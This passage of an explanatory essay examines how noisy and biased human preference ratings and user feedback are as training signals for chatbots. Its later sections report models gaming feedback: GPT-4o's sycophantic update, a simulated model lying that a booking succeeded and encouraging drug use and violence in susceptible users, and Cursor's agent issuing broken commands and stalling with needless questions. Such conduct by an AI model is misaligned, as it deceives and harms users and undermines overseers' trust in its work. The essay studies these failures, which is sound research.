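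On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 68% above, which measures how often two of a person's answers agree. Someone who departs from her usual answer 20% of the time (p = 0.8) would give the same answer twice about 68% of the time, so the least stable kidney choices were about as unstable as the choices between chatbot answers. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier and much smaller study of kidney choices, found a similar pattern, with people less consistent on the cases that divided participants.

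Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, estimating how much weight the person gave to each fact. If someone's answers changed while the fitted model stayed the same, noise was a likely explanation. If the model changed too, the person might have changed how they decided. The researchers divided people at the median on both measures:

| Answers to repeated cases | Fitted model | People | What happened over the sessions |
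|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more on the facts that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They did the same, starting from a more complicated approach |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They kept using many facts, with little change in the weights |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They changed the weights substantially |

The median split guarantees that about half the people count as unstable on each measure, so the table does not show how common instability is. The fitted models are estimated from 60 choices, so someone who answers erratically will produce a different estimate each session even if her values never change. The last group may therefore contain many people whose values were stable.

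Keswani and colleagues argue that instability was not just random, because people changed their answers more often on difficult cases. But random error would produce the same pattern, because when two options are nearly equal in value, a small error is enough to change which one a person picks.

The people who simplified their approach may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later choices. But they may instead have got tired and stopped reading all eight facts, which would make their earlier choices better evidence. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart, which is one reason to interview people about such decisions as well.

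### What pooling can and cannot fix

Developers can reduce noise by asking several people. If five raters share a preference and each expresses it with probability 0.8, the chance that at least three of them do so is

10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ = 0.94.

The same calculation for strong and slight preferences gives:

| First judgment | Same choice after three days | Implied p | Majority of five is right |
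|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 73.9% | 0.85 | 97% |
| Slightly better | 58.6% | 0.71 | 85% |
| All | 68.0% | 0.80 | 94% |

Results for groups are often highly repeatable. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's preferences about where advertisements appear in chatbot answers, then repeatedly split the data into random halves and compared the results. The reliability was about 0.97, where 1 means perfect agreement. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), the average answers of 30 new people correlated at 0.98 with the original averages, though people were judging how likely something was, not giving preferences.

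The 94% figure depends on all five raters having a preference. Agreement would also be 68% if 36% of raters had a firm preference and always expressed it, and the other 64% had none and picked at random, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. In that case a single rater would pick the better answer 68% of the time instead of 80%, and a majority of five would be right only 81% of the time.

Asking each person two or three times cannot distinguish these two situations. In both, all three answers would match 52% of the time. The predictions differ only slightly when each person is asked four times: all four answers would match 41% of the time for noisy raters with a real preference and 44% of the time for the mixture. A developer would need many repeated items to detect that difference.

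Nor does pooling remove a habit that raters share, such as trusting confident prose. Suppose each score is

score = value to the rater + shared bias + individual error.

If raters' individual errors are independent and average zero, averaging the scores of 100 raters reduces this error to about a tenth of a single rater's. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the raters share.

Two of the PluriHarms pairs illustrate the difference. In one, both versions asked how to find weaknesses in a piece of software. About 22% of people gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor request, a similar 24% gave very different scores, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Averaging the scores of some 90 people removed nearly all the effect of wording in the first case but left a gap of about 15 points in the second.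 If the two reactor requests really were equivalent, that gap is a bias the raters shared.

When raters share a bias, a larger group can pick the wrong answer more often than a smaller one. Suppose people would prefer answer B on reflection, but answer A is so fluently written that each rater has only a 40% chance of picking B. A majority of five raters will pick B 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 will pick it about 2% of the time. The larger group is more consistent because it almost always picks A, the wrong answer.

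### Agreement between raters

Developers measure agreement between raters far more often than they ask a rater the same question twice. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves.

They then ran their own test, in which 16 people labelled short texts, for example as offensive or not, and labelled them again two weeks later. People agreed with themselves 74.2% of the time and with one another 66.7% of the time. If everyone had held the same view and made only random errors, the two rates would have been equal. People's inconsistency alone would therefore produce disagreement in about 26% of cases, and differences between people added only seven or eight percentage points. The researchers had picked texts that earlier raters disagreed about, so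 both rates are probably lower than for ordinary material. Even so, a developer who sees two raters disagree a third of the time shouldn't assume they have different values.

People can also rate consistently over time but disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were, then saw some of the pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Every second rating was within one point of the first on a five-point scale. Different people agreed only modestly, with a score of 0.37 for overall similarity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These raters seem to have had stable but different ideas of similarity, so averaging their ratings would produce a compromise that few of them held.

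For ratings of AI answers, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, estimated how reliability grows with the number of raters. They took 100 conversations from PRISM, with two replies each, and had about nine people score every reply. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the replies. For a single rater reading text it was 0.24, which is poor. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of n raters is

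nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0.24, the average of five raters' scores has a reliability of 0.61, and the average of nine has a reliability of 0.74. This is less encouraging than the 94% for a majority of five, partly because that calculation assumed that everyone shared a preference, whereas real raters also differ in taste.

Broukhim and colleagues report that pairs of raters in earlier studies agreed 73–77% of the time on text summaries, 63% on Anthropic's early data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 60% on music. These numbers are hard to compare because two people agree more often when one option is obviously bad.

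### Scores, pairs and speech

Many developers ask people to choose between two answers rather than score each one, because they expect choices to be more reliable. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 graduate students. Each student judged the same 40 pairs of answers twice, once by scoring each answer from 1 to 5 and once by choosing one answer or declaring a tie.

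Neither direct choices nor scores were clearly better. Students agreed with one another on 59% of direct choices and on 54% of the choices implied by their scores. A student's direct choice matched the one implied by her own scores only 60% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format, and complete reversals made up 12% of cases. Students also seriously disagreed with one another on mostly different items in the two formats, so an answer that seems controversial in one format may not be in the other.

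Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that scores and choices may measure different things, which would fit Slovic's view that people construct preferences to suit the task. But the students never used the same format twice, so the study cannot separate the effect of format from ordinary inconsistency. Even when the format stayed the same, people who compared the same chatbot answers three days apart gave the same judgment only 68% of the time.

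Broukhim and colleagues had half their participants read the replies and the other half listen to a synthetic voice speak the same words. Listeners were at least as reliable as readers, with a reliability of 0.31 for one rater and 0.81 for about nine. But judged by their average scores, the two groups favoured the same reply for only 53 of the 100 prompts, barely more than chance.

Some of these disagreements were over replies with nearly equal scores, and the two groups agreed more often when the scores were far apart. The readers and listeners were also different people, which adds noise. Still, the medium seems to have changed people's preferences by different amounts for different prompts, so a developer could not correct for this with a single adjustment.

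Both groups gave higher scores to longer replies, and the effect was stronger among readers. Both also favoured the reply shown second. A developer can cancel out the effect of order by showing each reply first to half the raters. Length is harder to deal with, because every rater sees the same long answer and some people may want the extra detail.

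## What people say they want compared with what they rate highly

Raters tend to score longer answers higher, perhaps because they want the extra detail or because length impresses them. Researchers can learn more by asking the same people what they want. In PRISM's opening survey, which had no question about length, participants rated the importance of different qualities from 0 to 100. The average ratings were 90 for helpfulness, 89 for being factual and informative, 81 for safety and 54 for reflecting the participant's own values.

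### What the ratings reward

Comparing long and short answers across a whole dataset can mislead, because some people score everything generously and some models write answers that are both longer and better. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each reply only with other replies to the same message, scored by the same person. They modelled each score as

score = conversation effect + model effect + position effect + Σ (weight × feature) + error.

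The conversation effect accounts for whatever the replies have in common, such as how difficult the question is and how generous the rater is. The model effect accounts for how highly people usually rate that model, and the position effect accounts for where the reply appeared on the screen. If the tenant got four replies to her question about the deposit, the weight on length would reflect whether the longer ones scored higher than expected given their models and positions.

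Chen and colleagues used software to measure 12 features of each reply, and designed seven of them to match attributes in the survey. For safety, they counted cautionary phrases such as "be careful" and advice to seek professional help. Six of the features show the range of results:

| Feature of the reply | Attribute it was meant to match | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
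| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Complete text without repetition | Good writing | +1.58 |
| Cautionary phrases | Safety | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings. With the other features held constant, a reply one standard deviation longer than its competitors scored 5.56 points higher. That is small compared with the typical 52-point gap between the best and worst replies in a conversation. Together, the 12 features, model and position explained about 26% of the variation in scores within conversations. The rest presumably comes from personal taste, inconsistent ratings and content that the features don't capture.

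Cautionary phrases carried almost no weight, but participants may still have cared about safety. They did not see replies with more of these phrases as safer, so the count was probably a poor measure of safety. They gave the replies they chose an average safety rating of 85, the highest of the seven attributes. If they rarely saw unsafe replies, they couldn't show how much they disliked them.

### Whether length is a bias

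Other studies also find that people favour longer answers, though by varying amounts. In *PRISM-X*, each extra 100 characters in an opening reply multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by 1.57, so a reply 100 characters longer than an otherwise equally attractive one would be chosen 61% of the time. In the dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, the chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 956 characters compared with 940.

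The effect may be large in PRISM because replies were limited to 50 words. Another 20 words might answer part of the question that a shorter reply left out. In an answer of several hundred words, the last 20 are more likely to be repetition.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people choose between two anonymous models' answers. An answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3% better odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into 52–48. More bold text improved the odds by 11.0% and a more varied vocabulary by 16.8%. Length, bold text and lists often occur together, so their separate effects are uncertain. Vocabulary variety was almost unrelated to length, so its effect is easier to isolate.

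Adjusting for presentation moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that the adjusted ranking matched independent tests of ability better than the original did, as it should have if presentation were only a bias. They point out that a longer answer may be more complete, so correcting for length may remove credit for quality along with the bias.

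An experiment can separate the effect of length from that of content by making answers longer without adding content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model trained on human ratings tended to score them higher (+0.36). Lists were an exception. Reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, and people mostly made the same choices.

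People seem to reward longer answers largely because they usually contain more, and to dislike padding when they see it beside a concise version. A reward model may learn only that people choose longer answers. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when one answer used lists and the other didn't, people had chosen the one with lists 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models pick up such imbalances and exaggerate them. If so, the problem is partly what the models learn from the ratings, and asking raters to be more careful would not fix it. However, the participants could compare the padded answer with a concise version, and a user who sees only one answer may not notice the padding.

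### Stated priorities and ratings

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people who said they cared more about an attribute gave more weight to the feature designed to match it. Many participants had rated nearly everything as important, so the researchers measured each priority against the person's own average. For each standard deviation increase in an attribute's stated importance, the weight on the matching feature rose by only 0.09 points on average. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.25, so any real effect is small.

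The researchers got a different result when they replaced the text measures with other people's perceptions. They combined participants' ratings of their favourite replies on each attribute into a profile of each of the 21 models. With these profiles, the average effect of stated importance was 0.93. For example, participants who gave safety unusually high priority gave somewhat higher scores to models that other people perceived as safe. When the researchers matched each priority with the wrong attribute, the average effect was −0.06, which suggests that the result was not simply due to some people being better at recognising good models.

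An effect of 0.93 points is still small compared with the 5.56 points for length. The profiles also describe models rather than individual replies, and people who saw a model as strong on one attribute tended to see it as strong on the others. The result shows that stated priorities are only slightly informative about ratings.

#### Why the two results differ

The text measures were probably the main problem. To measure whether a reply was factual and informative, the software counted numbers and capitalised words. A reply that invented a court case for the tenant, with a name and date, would score well. Participants also perceived longer replies as more factual, so someone who says she values accuracy and then picks the longest reply may believe she is choosing the most accurate one. PRISM doesn't show whether she is right, because nobody checked the replies for accuracy.

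Participants' explanations fit this account. Their stated reasons for choosing a reply were closely related to how well they thought it did on each attribute (a standardised association of 0.55), but barely related to its length (0.045). People who chose a long reply because it seemed informative would naturally give its informativeness as their reason, rather than its length.

Poor self-knowledge is harder to dismiss in the kidney experiment by Keswani and colleagues, because participants saw a short list of facts about each patient and no software had to interpret what "factual" or "safe" meant. The researchers compared the weights people reported for these facts with the weights inferred from their choices. The gap was largest among people who answered most consistently. They relied on very few facts but reported that more were relevant. They may have misjudged how they decided, or they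 may have cared about a fact, such as the number of dependent children, that rarely changed which patient they picked.

What people want also depends on the request. In PRISM, length carried 1.68 points more weight in conversations about controversial subjects than in unguided ones, and it mattered more when the participant's message was long. A general statement such as "I like short answers" cannot reflect this. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) dealt with a similar problem by selecting the two values most relevant to each question from a user's questionnaire. The answers matched the user's values better than when the model received the whole profile. But they aimed to reflect the profile, not to predict which answers people would choose.

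The gap between 0.09 and 0.93 is strong evidence that the choice of measure matters. People may still know their own preferences poorly, which could explain why even the better measure found only a small effect.

#### Specific requests

People's specific requests were more informative about their ratings. Chen and colleagues searched the comments that PRISM participants could write after each conversation, and detected requests for longer or more detailed replies from 24% of participants and for shorter ones from 7%. People who had asked for shorter replies in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more.

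Extrapolating from these results suggests that someone who asked for shorter replies in all their other conversations would give length roughly no weight, or even prefer the shorter reply. The association was weaker but still clear when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. Oddly, a request made in the same conversation did not predict how much length mattered in that conversation. These estimates are rough because the search found only about a fifth of the requests that a human reader identified.

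Knowing people's stated priorities and specific requests did little to help predict their individual choices. Without personal information, a model ranked 65.8% of pairs of replies correctly. Adding stated priorities produced no detectable improvement, and adding specific requests raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. A better algorithm without personal information raised it by 1.11 points.

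People seem to differ in stable ways in how much they favour longer replies. The estimated weight on length averaged 0.23 on a standardised scale, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between participants. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants prefer shorter replies, other things being equal. But the median participant had only six conversations, which is too few to identify which participants those are.

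### The same people two years later

Stated priorities are more useful for training if they last. In 2023, PRISM participants wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. When 530 of them returned in September 2025 for *PRISM-X*, the researchers showed them their statements, and 92.0% agreed that these still reflected what they wanted. Over the same period, the share of them who used AI language models daily grew from 5.3% to 32.3%.

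This looks far more stable than the choices between chatbot answers, which people repeated only 68% of the time after three days. But endorsing one's own earlier statement is much easier than producing the same one from scratch, and few people would reject a wish for honest and helpful answers. When the researchers let participants edit their statements, 46.8% did. The changes averaged 121 characters, or around 20 words. *PRISM-X* calls these edits small, but 20 words can considerably change a statement of two to five sentences.

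The researchers also tested how much a developer gains by learning from each person's ratings separately. They started with a small Llama model and trained one version on everyone's PRISM ratings together. Another version also learned a separate set of adjustments for each participant. For a third, they wrote information about the participant into the model's instructions. Participants talked to these three and the original model without knowing which was which, then rated each conversation out of 100:

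| Version | Rating compared with the original model |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings | +4.33 |
| Trained with individual adjustments | +5.78 |
| Given written information about the participant | −3.61 |

Individual training therefore added only about 1.5 points beyond pooled training. People may mostly want the same things from short conversations, or their few conversations in 2023 may have contained too little information about them. The estimates of how much people differ in the length they prefer suggest that limited data is at least part of the explanation.

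The poor result for written information is only weak evidence that people's descriptions of themselves are useless. Some participants' models received only demographic details, such as age and employment, while others received a summary that combined the person's stated preferences with past conversations. These models also wrote the shortest replies, averaging 262 characters, compared with 306 for the original model. After the researchers adjusted for length, these models no longer ranked significantly lower. The models were also small, so a leading 2026 chatbot might make better use of the same information.

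Training on ratings also made the models more flattering, a trait the original survey did not cover. With length and other traits held constant, each extra point on a ten-point scale of flattery and excessive agreement was associated with a 2.25-point increase in participants' ratings.

Participants both scored and ranked the four models, and the two judgments often disagreed even though they covered the same conversations. Participants ranked their highest-scoring model first 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A survey from two years earlier cannot reasonably be expected to predict people's rankings better than the scores they gave minutes before.

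### Criteria written for particular questions

Asking people what they want from the answer to a particular question avoids some of the vagueness of general priorities. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant saw up to 20 prompts to which people with different values might want different answers. For each prompt they ranked four AI answers, explained their ranking and rated possible criteria for a good answer.

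One prompt asked whether people should stop eating beef. One answer set out several considerations, while the others argued from personal freedom, cultural heritage and the suffering of cows. Participants ranked the answers once by their own preference and once by what would be best for the world. One participant put the cultural heritage answer first in the personal ranking and last in the ranking for the world. Both rankings were preferences, so a developer would have to decide which to train on.

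OpenAI tested whether people agreed with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants ranked answers, and a language model ranked the same answers according to the document. The participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. But OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, so it might have predicted many of the participants' choices even without the document.

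#### From criteria to scores

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned the same participants' criteria into rubrics. After ranking the answers, each participant rated six supplied criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this"), and could also write and rate their own. For a question about whether universal basic income would help the US economy, people wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides, and did not want the model to hint that poorer people are lazy.

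The researchers used language models to remove criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or contradictory, which left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. The full rubrics kept all of these, even when they conflicted. For a shorter core version, the researchers merged similar criteria and kept up to four that were popular and compatible. The core score is the share of criteria that an answer meets. In the full version, each criterion that an answer meets contributes

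average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4),

and the researchers divide the total by the highest achievable score. Suppose 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 6. It contributes 6 × 2 = 12. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 contributes 10, almost as much, although nobody else has seen it. Another formula could reasonably give such criteria far less influence.

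#### How well the rubrics predicted choices

To test the rubrics, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original survey. They chose 140 prompts and took the most popular answer to each. A language model rewrote each answer twice, once to meet more of the criteria and once to be generally clearer and more helpful. Participants ranked the original and the two rewrites.

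Both new and returning participants preferred the answer with the higher rubric score in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings into a single order for each prompt, the full rubrics matched 75% of the pairwise orderings and the core rubrics matched 76%. Cutting the criteria from about 15 to four therefore seems to have kept most of the useful information.

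A success rate just over 60% sounds poor, but no single score can match everyone when people disagree. Suppose that 72% of people prefer the more popular answer in each pair, and that a rubric identifies the popular answer 75% of the time. It will match an individual's choice in

0.75 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 61%

of comparisons, about what the researchers found. Two people picked at random would agree with each other 0.72² + 0.28² = 60% of the time. On these assumptions, a rubric predicts someone's choice about as well as another person's choice does. Even a rubric that always identified the popular answer would be right only 72% of the time.

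This is only a rough guide, because the real split varies from pair to pair. An agreement rate of 60% is at the low end of the 60% to 77% range found in earlier studies. A low rate is plausible here because the researchers deliberately chose prompts on which people's values differ.

The rubrics did less well on the original four answers. The full version matched only 61% of the crowd's pairwise orderings and the core version 58%, even though participants had written and rated the criteria while looking at those answers. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing these figures directly with the 75%, because the sets of answers differed. The later test may also have favored the rubrics. A model had produced one of its three answers by adding material to meet the rubric's criteria, which probably made that answer longer and more complete, and people often prefer such answers anyway. The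 generic rewrite went through the same number of revisions, which makes the test fairer but does not guarantee equal length.

Oddly, a model applying OpenAI's own document agreed with participants about 80% of the time, while the participants' own criteria reproduced only about 60% of the crowd's orderings of the original answers. The two figures may measure agreement differently, but the gap suggests that a list of criteria misses much of what people respond to, or that the scoring formula combines the criteria badly.

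Badly written criteria can cause such failures. In *RubricBench* (2026), people who compared pairs of answers picked the correct one 92.0% of the time when they used criteria written by people, but only 61.0% when the criteria were written by a language model. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), researchers developed criteria through workshops with the communities concerned, and the resulting labels matched the communities' own for over 80% of images. The researchers who led the writing of each rubric also applied it, so they knew what it was meant to say, whereas a language model scoring thousands of answers has only the rubric's text.

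### When the two sources disagree

If someone says one thing and rates another highly, at least one of the measurements may simply be noisy. Random error limits how strongly two measures can correlate:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of one × reliability of the other).

Chen and colleagues split each participant's PRISM conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights separately for each half. The two sets correlated at only 0.02, which implies a reliability of about 0.04 for weights estimated from all of a person's conversations. If survey answers had a reliability of 0.7, the correlation between people's stated priorities and their estimated weights could not be expected to exceed √(0.04 × 0.7) = 0.17, even if everyone knew exactly what they wanted. A correlation of 0.1 would therefore not be evidence that people's ratings contradict what they say they want.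 The low reliability does not account for the average effect of 0.09 for text measures, because random errors in individual weights largely cancel out across some 1,400 people.

More data would reduce the noise, but even in perfectly reliable data, a mismatch would not show whether the stated preference or the rating was wrong. A researcher needs other evidence to determine that. Suppose the tenant says that accuracy matters most, then gives her highest score to a reply that cites a nonexistent law. The researcher can look up the law and find that her rating fails by her own standard, so her stated priority is the better guide.

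Suppose a user asks for shorter replies but keeps giving long ones higher scores. A researcher can't look up which of the two reflects what she wants. She may have little idea what she enjoys reading, or the long replies may win because they include the form she needs. She may also have been asking for less padding, in which case her request and her ratings are both accurate and word count is a poor measure of what she meant. The researcher could show her two replies with the same content, one of them padded, and then two of equal length, one of them with more content. If she rejects the padding and chooses the extra content, her request and her ratings are consistent.

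Agreement between the two sources can also mislead. CoVal's participants ranked the answers before they rated the criteria, so some may have favoured criteria that justified the ranking they had just given. People can also make the same mistake in both. A tenant who cannot tell a real law from an invented one may say she wants legal references, then rate a reply highly because it contains three, even if all three are invented.

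## Feedback from everyday use of AI products

When the landlord's lawyer replies, the tenant may learn that the chatbot made up the laws. She could then click thumbs-down, ask the chatbot for a corrected letter, or stop using it. Each of these leaves a record the company can learn from, and unlike a paid rater, she has a deposit at stake.

### What each signal records

| Signal | What it records | Who supplies it |
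|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down, emoji | The user felt strongly enough to click | A small group who choose to respond |
| Follow-up message | Often what was wrong or missing | People still trying to get a usable answer |
| Keeping, editing or deleting the AI's work | Whether the work was good enough to use | People who use the output, such as programmers |
| Return visit | The user came back, for whatever reason | Everyone who uses the product |

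Very few users click to give feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used as its signal the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message. About 0.1% of messages received one. The hearts were concentrated in areas such as companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks can misrepresent the users who don't click. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 1% of them click thumbs-up, while 10% of the 100 dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. The developer receives nine thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down, so only 47% of the feedback is positive although 90% of users are satisfied. The developer can still use clicks to compare two versions of a chatbot if users' clicking habits are the same for both. If one version makes satisfied users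 more likely to click, it will get more thumbs-up without satisfying more users.

Follow-up messages are more plentiful. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. More than half of the messages later in a conversation contained feedback. Most of it was negative, with users rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, explaining how to fix it or asking for missing detail. Praise was rare and sometimes came from users who had got a model to break its safety rules and wanted it to continue.

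The code suggestions programmers keep reveal a lot about what they find useful. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used live user behaviour to train the model that suggests code as people type. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users had previously accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 25 of 79, getting about as much useful code with 21 fewer interruptions.

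Return visits are the hardest signal to interpret because people come back out of habit as well as satisfaction. Han and colleagues found that new users had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week when the share of messages they marked with a heart on the first day was ten percentage points higher. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and someone who already likes chatbots may both click hearts and come back.

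### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

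A small addition can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.8. If w is the weight on thumbs-up, the totals are

honest answer = 1.0 + 0.2w

flattering answer = 0.7 + 0.8w.

The honest answer scores higher until w reaches 0.5, and above that the flattering answer does. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its weights.

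OpenAI's offline tests of the update, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users while others kept the old one, and those who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the company was checking the model partly with the signal it had just trained on. Such a test cannot reveal that the signal is misleading. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because users had responded well.

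The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI spent two days monitoring usage and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But a New York Times investigation, as summarised by the news site The Decoder, found that the team responsible for the model's tone had considered the update too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The investigation also found that the update did better in A/B tests because users came back more often. If this is right, OpenAI had a clearer warning than its own account suggests, and it was misled by return visits as well as by thumbs-up and thumbs-down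 ratings.

OpenAI had published a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, earlier that week. In it, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. In the later account, it also planned changes to its release process. It would test for sycophancy, allow problems of personality or honesty to block a launch even when the metrics looked good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try certain models early. OpenAI did not say in either account that it had stopped training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

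Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode is weak evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone caused the sycophancy. It is much stronger evidence that a model can do well on clicks, comparisons and usage and still have a problem serious enough for its developer to withdraw it within days. User feedback helped cause the problem but probably also helped reveal it, since it was among the signals that alerted OpenAI over that weekend.

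### What models learn from users' approval

Several months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had demonstrated a more extreme version of the problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small Llama 3 model on approval from users simulated by other language models. The model learned to tell users that a flight booking had succeeded when it had failed. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who rewarded encouragement.

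In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. If 98% of users approve only of good advice and 2% approve only of harmful advice, a chatbot that always gives good advice earns 98% approval, while one that adapts its advice to each group earns 100%. Paid raters create less incentive to adapt advice in this way, because the chatbot usually has no information about them.

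Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the change. Williams and colleagues also tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking.

No real people took part, and the researchers wrote the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. In the 2% experiment they described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent, although they report that the result held without these descriptions. The study shows what training can do if some users give this kind of feedback, but it cannot measure how many real users do.

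Later work used real products. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight they gave to the predicted chance of a heart. They then tested each version on at least a million live prompts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
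| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The main change was a more cheerful tone. But messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart, so the chatbot also learned to say goodbye, sometimes in every reply, even when the user was continuing the conversation. The 28% gain was also small in absolute terms. Hearts rose from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages, which is little evidence of what users thought of the rest.

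Coding agents can also learn to game programmers' feedback. Cursor retrains its coding agent on users' interactions as often as every five hours. In one A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. According to a daily.dev summary of the company's post, the agent also learned to issue broken commands to avoid negative rewards and to delay edits by asking unnecessary questions.

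In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They classified the conversations by "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation might lead someone to believe something false, or to hand over a moral judgment or personal decision to the AI. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

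Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief also gave more thumbs-up than average. But approval was well below average among users who had acted against their values on the AI's advice, and many of them said they regretted it. People can rate a bad answer down once they notice the harm, but someone who has been misled often doesn't notice. The data cannot show whether the same users would have preferred different answers, and only trials that follow people for weeks can show how such conversations affect them.

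Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the rate of such replies. A developer can therefore train a reward model that avoids some of the bias in users' clicks, though this one did little to discourage disempowering replies.

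These studies of real products show chatbots gaming feedback and users approving of potentially harmful conversations. None of them shows a chatbot learning to single out susceptible users, which did happen in the simulation.

### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

Social media companies have trained on user behaviour for much longer. In a study by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 806 American Twitter users installed software that collected two sets of tweets in February 2023. One contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, based on predictions of what they would reply to, share or linger over. The other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to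 see more like each one.

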